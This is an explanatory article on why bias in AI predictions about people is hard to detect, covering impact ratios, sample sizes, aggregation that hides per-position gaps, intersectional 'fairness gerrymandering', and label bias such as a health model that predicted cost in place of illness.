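# Why bias in AI predictions about people is hard to see, and the harm it can do

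## What a biased prediction is

Bias in an AI prediction is a systematic difference in how a model treats or serves people of different groups. A prediction is an estimate about a person. It can concern the future, such as the chance that an applicant will repay a loan or do well in a job, or a present fact that nobody has checked yet, such as whether a patient has a disease. People usually call a numerical prediction a score.

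Many institutions now act on such estimates. Many workers apply for jobs through AI screeners, according to *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) by Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination. Lenders estimate whether an applicant will repay, and approve, refuse or price the loan accordingly. Hospitals and insurers estimate which patients will need the most care. Welfare agencies score claims for the risk of fraud or error and investigate the high scorers. Police forces use crime forecasts to plan patrols. Many US courts consult COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts the dispute over whether COMPAS is fair, which began in 2016. Chatbots make looser predictions. A language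 model may pick up signs of a user's age, sex or origin from their writing, and its advice may change as a result.

### From application to decision

Suppose a woman applies for a job in a call centre. The employer must already have decided what its model should predict, because "a good employee" can't be measured directly. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, a statement to the EEOC, point out that someone must first turn the wish for good candidates into a question about one measurable property, and that reasonable people will disagree about which property to use. This employer chooses whether a person stays in the job for at least a year. Its personnel files record who stayed, and that recorded result is the outcome label, which the model learns to predict. If the employer had chosen calls handled per hour, the same files would have produced a different model,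 possibly with a different effect on protected groups, meaning people who share a trait (race, sex, age, disability) on which the law restricts discrimination.

In training, a computer searches the files for the details that best separate the people who stayed from the people who left. Nobody specifies in advance which details matter. In a simple model, each detail gets a weight, so that earlier call-centre work raises an applicant's score and gaps between jobs lower it. The model applies these weights to the applicant's résumé and test answers to produce a score, say 0.58.

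A score has no effect until someone uses a rule to act on it. This employer interviews everybody who scores 0.60 or above, so the applicant gets a rejection email. The 0.60 is the threshold, the score at which the decision changes, and it reflects how many interviews the employer can conduct and how much it wants to avoid a bad hire. The applicant would have got an interview with the same score if the threshold had been 0.55. Some employers set no fixed number and interview the forty highest-ranked applicants instead. The threshold is then the fortieth applicant's score, so whether this applicant gets an interview depends partly on who else applied that week.

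A difference between groups can come from the label, the files, the choice of inputs or the threshold, and a rejected applicant can't tell which from the rejection email.

### Counting decisions and counting errors

The simplest way to look for bias is to count decisions by group. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get the favourable outcome. In an example from *The Rules of the City of New York*, which include definitions for audits of automated hiring tools, 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview, so their selection rate is 40%. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If the most selected group has a rate of 60%, the impact ratio for Hispanic women is 40/60, or about 0.67. For tools that produce scores, the city also allows auditors to compare scoring rates, the share of each group that scores above the whole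 sample's median.

An impact ratio of 0.67 would fail the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. The rule comes from 1978 guidelines, which the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency now plans to rescind. Under the version in force in 2024, enforcers could disregard some ratios below 0.8 and count some above it as evidence of a problem (EEOC, 2024). If ten people from each of two groups apply and the employer picks five from one and three from the other, the ratio is 0.6, but one more pick from theSecond group would raise it to 0.8, and enforcers could disregard a gap based on such small numbers. If 1,000 people from each group apply and the employer picks 500 and 420, the ratio is 0.84, which passes, but chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in a thousand tries. Enforcers could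 still count such a gap if it was significant in both statistical and practical terms. The rule is meant to catch what lawyers call disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group, whatever the intent behind it.

Selection rates don't show whether the decisions were right. Checking that requires cases with a known result, which lenders have for the people who got loans. Suppose a lender runs its model on 100 past borrowers from one group and flags those the model predicts will default.

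| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Repaid | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The base rate is how common the predicted outcome is in the group, here 20 in 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of people *without* the outcome whom the model wrongly flags, here 8 of the 80 who repaid, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of people *with* the outcome whom the model misses, here 5 of the 20 who defaulted, or 25%. The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flagged people who turned out fine, which is 8 of 23, or about 35%. A reliable borrower would use the false positive rate to judge how likely the model is to flag her by mistake, while a loan officer looking at a flag would use the other figure to judge how likely the flag is to be wrong.

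If the false positive rate were 10% in one group and 20% in another, reliable borrowers in the second group would be twice as likely to be wrongly refused a loan. Which error harms people depends on what the model predicts. The lender's model predicts a bad outcome, so its false positives harm borrowers. The call centre's model predicts a good outcome, so the people harmed are the false negatives, applicants who would have stayed for years but never got an interview.

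### A group's record applied to one person

A prediction about a person is usually a claim about a group, applied to that person. In the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), nine US agencies write that automated systems commonly find patterns in large bodies of data and then apply them to new data. For example, a model may find that borrowers with short credit histories default more often, which anyone with the records can check by counting. To make a prediction about a new applicant, the model finds past borrowers who resemble her on the recorded details and gives her their default rate. If 30% of them defaulted, it gives her a 30% chance of defaulting, which sounds like a claim about her in particular.

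It is hard to call any single risk score wrong when the score is a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a score that means 70% of the people who receive it will reoffend. If 70% of them do, the score was accurate, even for the 30% who did not. When a phone fails to recognise its owner, we know it has made a mistake about that person, but we can check a 70% forecast only by looking at what happens to many people.

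It also means that a person has no single correct score. Suppose that of 1,000 past borrowers with credit histories shorter than two years, 300 defaulted. A lender that records only the length of the history will give every new applicant with a history that short a risk of 0.30. Suppose also that 400 of the 1,000 had always paid their rent on time, and only 32 of those 400 defaulted. A second lender, which also records rent payments, will give a new applicant who has the same short history but always pays her rent on time a risk of 0.08. Each score matches the default rate in the group it comes from, but if both lenders refuse anyone above 0.20, only the second will lend to her.

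Barocas and Selbst treat this as a problem of granularity, the level of detail at which a model sorts people, and argue that it harms some groups more than others. Employers put great weight on the reputation of an applicant's college, which may reveal little about skill at the job. Members of some protected groups graduate from well-known colleges at lower rates, so a model that sorts by college will pass over capable people in those groups more often. Barocas and Selbst note that some companies have found overlooked talent by using finer detail, but collecting it costs money, whereas the college's name is already on the résumé.

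Like a model's prediction, a loan officer's hunch about a stranger rests on earlier customers who seemed similar. But a model fixes the comparison in advance and applies it to everyone. In complex models, nobody could list the members of the comparison group, because the estimate blends a very large number of overlapping patterns.

### Three meanings of "bias"

People use the word "bias" to mean at least three things. To a statistician, bias is error that leans consistently in one direction. In an audit, it usually means a measured difference between groups, such as in selection rates or error rates. In ordinary speech and in much of the law, it means unjust discrimination. The three often occur together, which is one reason people confuse them, but each can occur alone.

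A lender trains its model on records from prosperous years. When a recession comes, the model underestimates every applicant's risk of default by five percentage points. This statistical error loses the lender money, but no one suffers discrimination, because it affects every group equally.

A clinic uses a model that predicts hip fractures to choose whom to invite for a bone scan. It invites 30% of its patients over 75 and 3% of those under 50. Older people break their hips far more often, and the model's estimates are accurate. Few people would say that the clinic has wronged its younger patients, even though the gap is tenfold and discrimination law protects age in many settings.

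In the third case, an employer has an accurate model and 100 applicants of each sex. The women score higher on average, and the employer does not want women to outnumber men, so it sets the threshold at 0.70 for women and 0.60 for men and interviews 30 of each. The impact ratio is 1.0 and the scores contain no error, yet a woman who scores 0.65 is denied an interview that a man with the same score gets, because she is a woman. The employer also turns away a larger share of the capable women than of the capable men, which the impact ratio does not measure. Finding no difference on one measure therefore does not rule out a difference on another.

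A vendor who proves that a model is accurate has addressed bias in the sense of error, but possibly not in the sense of a difference between groups or an injustice. An impact ratio of 0.67 establishes a difference, but not whether it is unjust. That depends on what caused the difference, whether the trait that separates the groups bears on the decision, and what the decision-maker owes the people it judges. History also matters. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of a machine learning textbook, explains that race and gender receive special concern because, unlike one employer's arbitrary preference, both have shut people out of jobs, education, credit and housing all at once.

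Researchers also switch between meanings of bias. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) criticises them for blurring statistical notions of bias with classification errors. Kasy also objects that most definitions reflect the decision-maker's interests, because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. Under such a definition, a lender that rejects applicants from a poor neighbourhood because this maximises its profit is not biased. Kasy proposes that researchers instead study how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between groups and within them. This is a better guide to harm, but it requires far more information than an impact ratio does.

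### Where the idea came from

Concern about algorithmic bias is older than machine learning. Birhane (2026) traces it to Joseph Weizenbaum in *Algorithmic Bias*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Weizenbaum worked on an early computer system for the Bank of America in the 1950s and came to think that computers helped large institutions reinforce their existing hierarchies. In the 1970s and 1980s, the philosopher Langdon Winner argued against the idea that technology is a neutral tool.

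In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published the first widely used classification of bias in computer systems, which sorts bias by where it arises. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, as when a lending program carries over a bank's old habit of refusing certain districts. Technical bias comes from technical limits. For example, a name field that cuts off long surnames might cause more failed credit checks among people with two surnames. Emergent bias appears only in use, as when a bank applies a model built for one country's borrowers in another country. Friedman and Nissenbaum counted discrimination as bias only if it was both systematic and unfair, which excluded consistent errors with no unfair result and single unfair acts. The term is now used more loosely. Birhane's definition covers outcomes that are unjust, inaccurate "or otherwise disparate".

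Twenty years after Friedman and Nissenbaum's work, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) examined bias in data mining, the search for useful patterns in large sets of records, and its treatment under US employment law. Barocas and Selbst accepted that data mining could reduce discrimination by basing hiring on better evidence and leaving less room for individual prejudice. They also showed how an employer with no wish to discriminate could do so anyway. If managers had given disabled workers lower ratings than colleagues who performed equally well, a model trained on those ratings would learn to do the same. A model could also disadvantage a group by accurately measuring a trait that past exclusion had left unevenly distributed.

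Barocas and Selbst expected unintentional discrimination from data mining to be far more common than the deliberate kind, and easier to overlook. It arises from how a model is made and used, without any programmer having chosen it, so they warned that its source can be unusually hard to find or to explain to a court. They worried less about employers using data mining to hide deliberate prejudice. This is possible in principle, but intentional discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from such an elaborate method.

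## Why single outcomes and overall averages hide bias

Someone has to notice a bias before anyone can look for its cause, and the person it affects usually has the least evidence of it. The call-centre applicant who scored 0.58 has only a rejection email. To find out whether her sex made a difference, she would need to know what the employer would have told a man with the same work history and test answers. Perhaps no such man applied, and if one did, she never saw his email. She may not even know that a model scored her, because an employer can send the same email whether a recruiter or a program rejected her.

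### What one person can learn from rejections

The evidence for or against discrimination in a specific case is often ambiguous, as *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) notes, and people differ in how well they detect discrimination and how readily they assume it. Partial information can also mislead people. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, found that people overlook facts they could infer but aren't shown, and expect the list they see to be evenly balanced. Suppose 100 men and 20 women apply for a job and the employer hires half of each. The list of new hires, with 50 men and 10 women, looks biased even though men and women were hired at the same rate. If far more women than men applied, an even list can look fair even though women were hired at a lower rate.

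Even someone who applies for many jobs can learn only a little about bias from her own results. Suppose employers select 10% of applicants from one group and 8% of equally good applicants from another. A person with a 10% chance each time has a 12% chance of twenty rejections in a row (0.9^20), and a person with an 8% chance each time has a 19% chance. Twenty rejections are therefore not unusual for either person, and are only about one and a half times as likely for the person in the disadvantaged group. If she initially thought 8% and 10% were equally likely to be her chance, twenty rejections should raise her belief in the lower figure from 50% to about 61%.

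She could learn more about her chances from a much longer run, but still not the reason for them. The plaintiff in one lawsuit says that Workday's screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). Someone with a 10% chance at each of 100 separate jobs would be rejected from all of them about once in 38,000 tries, so after 100 straight rejections we can safely conclude that the chance was lower. The reason could be the person's race or age, but it could also be a missing qualification, or that similar software scored every application in a similar way.

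### How many people a comparison needs

Someone with access to everybody's results could compare the two selection rates directly. But luck affects group rates too, and a small gap takes a surprisingly large number of people to confirm. The usual formula for the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true selection rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, so if the groups have the same rate, the test will wrongly find a gap 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, so if the gap is real, the test will detect it 80% of the time. The part in square brackets measures how much individual outcomes vary. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

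For rates of 10% and 8%, the part in brackets is 0.09 + 0.0736 = 0.1636 and the squared gap is 0.0004, so the formula gives about 3,200 people in each group.

| True selection rates | Impact ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 385 |
| 10% and 5% | 0.50 | 430 |
| 10% and 8% | 0.80 | 3,200 |
| 10% and 9% | 0.90 | 13,500 |

If 10% of applicants from one group get interviews and only 8% from another do, the second group loses a fifth of its interviews. Yet an employer with 200 applicants from each group would detect that gap only about 11% of the time. The same impact ratio is far easier to confirm when the employer selects about half of all applicants, so bias is harder to see when the favourable outcome is rare, as in competitive hiring.

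### Sending matched applications

Researchers can create the comparison that an applicant lacks by running a correspondence study. They send employers fictitious applications with a randomly assigned signal of group membership, usually a name, and count the replies. Random assignment makes the applications otherwise equally good on average, so a large enough gap in replies must come from how employers respond to the names. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) reanalyses two earlier American studies in which employers called back applicants with Black-sounding names less often, by 3.1 percentage points in one study and 2.6 in the other.

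*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports by far the largest experiment of this kind in the United States. The researchers sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the country's largest employers. They picked up to 125 vacancies at each company, each in a different county, and sent each vacancy up to four pairs of applications. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Software filled in the schools, past jobs and dates of birth at random. The researchers then monitored the applicants' phone numbers and email accounts for 30 days to see whether the employer got in touch.

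Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap was 2.1 points after adjustment for other résumé details. The impact ratio is about 0.92, which would pass the four-fifths rule, and no single applicant could have noticed the difference. A real person with a Black name who sent twenty such applications would expect to hear back from 4.6 employers, compared with 5.0 for someone with a white name.

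The average also hid large differences between companies. Kline and colleagues estimated that the 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. The average gap between men and women was close to zero because some companies favoured men, others favoured women, and the two roughly cancelled out.

Identifying which companies discriminated was harder than showing that companies differed. Kline and colleagues identified 23 that discriminated against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of mistakes on such a list to 5%. By the same standard, they could name only one company that discriminated against men and none that discriminated against women, although they were confident that such companies existed. The formula above helps explain why. A simple comparison of 25.1% with 23.0% needs about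 6,500 applications per group, but each company received at most about 500 per group. Even an experiment this big could identify mostly those companies whose gaps were well above average.

This evidence covers employers' first responses, whether a recruiter or a program made them. Gaps varied little between the outside vendors that run companies' hiring websites, so Kline and colleagues thought it unlikely that screening algorithms explained why some companies discriminated more than others. The method also detects only different responses to a name. If a model ignores names but scores one group lower because of how its members answer a test, it would treat each matched pair identically, and researchers would find no difference. To detect that kind of bias, they need the results of real applicants.

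### How an overall average conceals a gap in every job

An employer or vendor has those results but can still miss a bias by combining figures that should be examined separately. Suppose one model screens applicants for warehouse jobs and another screens applicants for finance jobs, and each kind of job gets 400 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
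|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 200 of 400 (50%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 0.71 |
| Finance | 280 of 400 (70%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.71 |
| Both together | 480 of 800 (60%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 1.00 |

Both models fail the four-fifths rule, even though the combined figures show perfect equality. Group B's advantage in warehouse jobs does not help a member of that group who wants to work in finance.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found a less extreme version of this in the records of pymetrics, a company that sold screening tests made up of short online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave every applicant a score between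 0 and 1 and, in the form the researchers analysed, recommended those above 0.5. Employers typically rejected the rest. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4,197,168 applications, by about 3.4 million people, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Because the records link each person's applications to different employers, the researchers could count how often people failed everywhere they applied.

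Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio, which compares Black applicants with white applicants, is 0.90, above the four-fifths (0.80) threshold. An earlier analysis of pooled results by researchers from pymetrics also found no gap that would prompt scrutiny under US rules.

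Bommasani and colleagues objected to combining jobs, because the US guidelines apply to each job separately. If a vendor recommended only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses, the totals for men and women could still match. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation for each position, and counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

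| Group | Positions with enough data | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

About one in ten positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, but those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. The affected positions were popular, and a gap is easier to confirm where more people apply. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have advanced.

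Grouping the positions by occupation still hid most of the adverse impact. Management jobs together had an impact ratio of 0.87 for Black applicants, yet 5 of the 34 management positions with enough data had adverse impact on those applicants. New York City's guidance on auditing hiring tools appears to let vendors merge data from many employers and positions, which would also hide adverse impact in individual positions.

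Missing data limits how far these counts can be trusted. About 60% of applicants had no race on record, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. The researchers did not guess the missing answers, so they could not check 974 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. They expect the true total of adverse impact to be higher than their count, which seems right because positions without data can't add to the count. But the percentage could be off in either direction if applicants who stated their race tended to do better or worse on the games than those who did not.

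The other is luck, since anyone who tests hundreds of positions will find some large gaps by chance. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows and limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged results to 5%. Without the correction, they would have counted 136 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants instead of 82, and 46 with adverse impact on Hispanic applicants instead of 6. They note that the uncorrected counts may be just as relevant to enforcement, since the EEOC can choose to investigate individual employers.

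Requiring statistical significance also excludes gaps that may well be real. For example, if a position has 300 white applicants and only 30 Black applicants, the gap between selection rates of 60% and 43% would not be statistically significant, although the impact ratio is 0.72.

None of this shows that pymetrics or its clients broke the law. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, or of how well the games predicted performance at work, and an employer may be able to justify a test that has adverse impact. The results also come from one vendor with an unusual kind of test. But pymetrics aimed to remove bias from each model in advance, and outside researchers, in a study it funded, confirmed that the seven models they inspected were trained with a constraint meant to do this. Large gaps still appeared among real applicants, and the pooled figures did not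 show them.

### Combinations of traits

Even an audit that looks at one job at a time can miss bias if it divides people up too coarsely. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give an extreme example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. In a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, a model accepts only the Black men and the white women. It therefore accepts 50% of each sex and 50% of each race. Separate audits by sex and by race would both find equal acceptance rates, although the model rejects every Black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, and stress that it can happen without any intent.

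Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) made the problem widely known. The study tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. IBM's program misclassified 12% of the faces overall, but 35% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. The overall error rate would not have shown how badly the program did on darker-skinned women, and neither would the separate rates for women and for darker-skinned people.

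Those programs are long out of date, and guessing gender is a different task from face recognition, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The main tests of face recognition come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body. In 2019 NIST reported that accuracy differed between demographic groups in most of the algorithms it examined. Accuracy has since risen a great deal, with error rates roughly halving every two years in some tests where people cooperate with the camera, according to the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. But the systems still make more errors with women than with men, and more with Black people than with white people. These gaps may be larger with poor surveillance images, where they are also harder to measure. In the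 related task of estimating age, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that both average errors and demographic disparities were falling among the newest algorithms.

An overall error rate can hide differences between groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists how often each face recognition algorithm makes a false match, which means taking two different people for the same person. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that this happens in 3 of every 100,000 comparisons overall, which gives all the algorithms the same overall rate. They differ in the gap between their best and worst rates among 50 groups, defined by region of birth, age and sex. A buyer who looked only at the overall rate would not see that gap.

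The pymetrics records contain a similar pattern. Only 0.56% of applications from women as a whole went to positions with adverse impact on women. But when Bommasani and colleagues divided applicants by both race and sex, 43.84% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. The figure for Black men was 35.43%, so race accounts for most of the high figure for Black women, and the researchers describe the disparities as similar for both sexes. Part of the rise from the 25.87% for all Black applicants may also come from the method. An impact ratio compares a group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, and dividing people into more groups makes it more likely that the top rate is partly due to luck.

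Kearns and colleagues found that standard machine learning methods produced violations of this kind on real data. A later survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes follow-up work from 2019 in which common techniques for making models fairer often equalised results for each trait separately but left large gaps for combinations of traits. A developer could apply such a technique, confirm that it worked for race and for sex, and wrongly conclude that the model was fair.

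Tests that change one person's details can also miss the effects of combinations of traits. A tester might change an applicant's sex from female to male and see whether the score changes. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* that comparing two versions at a time misses wider patterns. They searched through different combinations of protected traits while keeping everything else about a person fixed. One model that predicted income had 90 possible combinations, and in the worst cases these produced about 18 clearly different levels of score for an otherwise identical person. Such cases were rare, about 4 of the roughly 2,245 problem cases they found, so a tester who tried a few changes at random would probably never find one.

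### Why testing every small group is not enough

Testing every combination of traits quickly becomes impractical because each added yes-or-no trait doubles the number of groups. Ten such traits divide people into 1,024 groups, and 10,000 applicants spread evenly among them would leave about ten in each. Finding out whether a model treats any subgroup unfairly can also be computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, it is as hard as a learning problem for which nobody expects a fast method that always works. In practice, they successfully used ordinary learning methods to search for badly treated groups in a set of crime data with 18 protected attributes.

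The statistical obstacle is harder to overcome. Suppose an auditor makes 100 comparisons, each between two groups of 200 people. Ten of them involve a real gap, with selection rates of 10% and 8%, and the other ninety involve none. At the usual 5% significance level, the auditor should expect four or five false alarms from the ninety. With groups this small, each real gap has only about an 11% chance of being detected, so the auditor should expect to find one of the ten. The auditor's list of suspected biases would have five or six entries, most of them wrong, and would omit nine of the real ones.

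A stricter standard reduces false alarms but misses more real gaps. If the auditor divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests and requires 0.05%, there will probably be no false alarms, but the chance of detecting each real gap falls to about 0.3%. Restoring that chance to 80% would take about 7,600 people in each group, instead of the 3,200 needed for a single comparison. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict, but it can't make up for the lack of data in small groups.

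Looking only at the largest gap between groups does not avoid the problem. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) defines a model's unfairness as the largest difference in average decisions between any two groups. This is a useful measure, but it is easy to overestimate from small samples. If a model accepts exactly half of every group, and an auditor checks 50 people from each of twenty groups, the highest and lowest acceptance rates will differ by about 26 percentage points on average. A typical result would be 63% for one group and 37% for another, which gives an impact ratio below 0.6 even though the model has no bias. Ajarra and Basu consider direct estimation too demanding for realistic audits, and propose choosing the cases to check so that each reveals as much as possible about the differences between groups.

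Auditors must also decide which groups to test. Kearns and colleagues point out that any model that makes mistakes is "unfair" to the set of people it got wrong, and with enough traits to choose from, someone could describe that set after the fact and call it a group. They therefore limit the search to groups that a simple rule can define, which makes reliable results possible if there is enough data. Their measure also multiplies the size of a gap by the group's share of the population, so a 40-point gap for 1% of the population counts the same as a 2-point gap for 20%. This weighting helps auditors avoid mistaking noise for bias, but it also means that a model can treat a small group severely and still pass the audit.

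Even a very large dataset can have too few examples of some groups to measure their error rates reliably. For one part of its 2019 study, NIST used 8.2 million police photographs. They yielded 1,954,864 comparisons between two pictures of the same Black man, but only 10,995 between two pictures of the same Asian woman. If an algorithm failed to match 1 pair in 1,000 in every group, NIST would expect about 1,955 failures among the Black men and 11 among the Asian women. Chance could easily turn that 11 into 6 or 16, which would make the algorithm's error rate for Asian women look about 45% lower or higher than its rate for everyone else.

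## How training data hide bias: skewed outcome records and proxies for group membership

Larger samples would solve the problem of small groups, but they do not help when the records are wrong in a consistent way. Developers usually set aside some past cases from the training files and test the model by comparing its predictions with the recorded outcomes. If the files understate how ill one group is, the model learns to understate it too, and its predictions look accurate in the test because they match the files.

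### How a model can pass its test and still be biased

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients from group A, 1,000 from group B, and 400 places in a programme that offers extra nursing care. The two groups are equally ill. But patients in group B live farther from clinics and find it harder to take time off work, so they receive $1,500 of treatment a year for each chronic illness, compared with $2,000 for patients in group A.

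| Chronic illnesses | Patients in each group | Yearly spending, group A | Yearly spending, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| 2 | 300 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| 3 | 200 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | 100 | $8,000 | $6,000 |

The hospital wants to help its sickest patients. It has spending records for everyone, so it trains a model to predict next year's spending from past bills. The predictions are correct to the dollar for every patient. The 400 highest belong to 300 people from group A and 100 from group B, because a patient in group B with four illnesses costs only as much as a patient in group A with three. These 400 include everyone in group A with at least three illnesses, but leave out 200 of the 300 people in group B who are that ill. Comparing selection rates would reveal the gap, 30% for group A against 10% for group B, but the records would seem to justify it, since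 group B's care really does cost less.

Suppose a second model uses only the number of illnesses. It predicts the average, $1,750 per illness, and is off by $500 on average. But it gives equally ill people the same score, so about 200 places go to each group. A hospital that chose the model with the smaller average error would choose the biased one.

Giving a model more data can make it worse at predicting what its users care about. In the hospital example, past bills improve the prediction of spending, which is the outcome label, but worsen the prediction of illness, which is what the hospital cares about. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) challenges the view of many developers that they should give a model all the data they have, because useful details will improve its predictions and useless ones will do no harm.

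### A health model that predicted cost instead of illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this problem in a commercial model used across the United States. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. Hospitals and insurers used the model to choose patients for care management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex needs. The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 43,539 white patients and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme, and doctors were prompted to consider it for those above the 55th.

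The model used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Its outcome label was total medical spending in the following year, a reasonable choice because the programme was partly meant to save money and sicker people usually cost more.

Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar medical costs, so the model looked unbiased when judged by spending. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But the researchers also had diagnoses and laboratory results, which showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure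 and anaemia.

The two comparisons differ because Black patients had medical costs $1,801 lower per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to reach a clinic or get away from work and children, and that mistrust or doctors' biases may also reduce care. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors and found that those with Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care.

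To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on patients' actual health, which no model has in advance. The researchers also trained three new models in the same way, without race, to predict different outcomes, and comparing these models is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve.

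| Outcome label | Black share of the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in that top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in that top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The new group also accounted for more of the hospital's chronic illness but less of the spending.

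The model's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the maker planned to include such improvements in a future version, but neither the plan nor the test shows that hospitals ever used a corrected model. The study did not name the maker. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight large insurers, two hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the study. The Society had earlier evaluated the ten most widely used models of this kind, and had also measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

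More careful checking of the same records would not have exposed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check, because it is a reliable, well-measured indicator of how much care people use. The check would not have tested whether people who need the same care use the same amount. According to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023), observational data alone cannot show whether a gap between groups comes from skewed labels or from a real difference. To find out, researchers need either a second measure of health and some assumptions about it, or a dedicated study.

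Even the count of chronic illnesses may have understated how much sicker the Black patients were, because a person who rarely sees a doctor gets fewer diagnoses as well as fewer bills.

### Outcomes that nobody can record

The hospital had spending records for every patient, but in lending and pretrial release, the decision determines whether there will be an outcome to record. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it gives them loans, and a court finds out whether defendants reoffend before trial only if it releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a term from a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions of the system it is supposed to improve.

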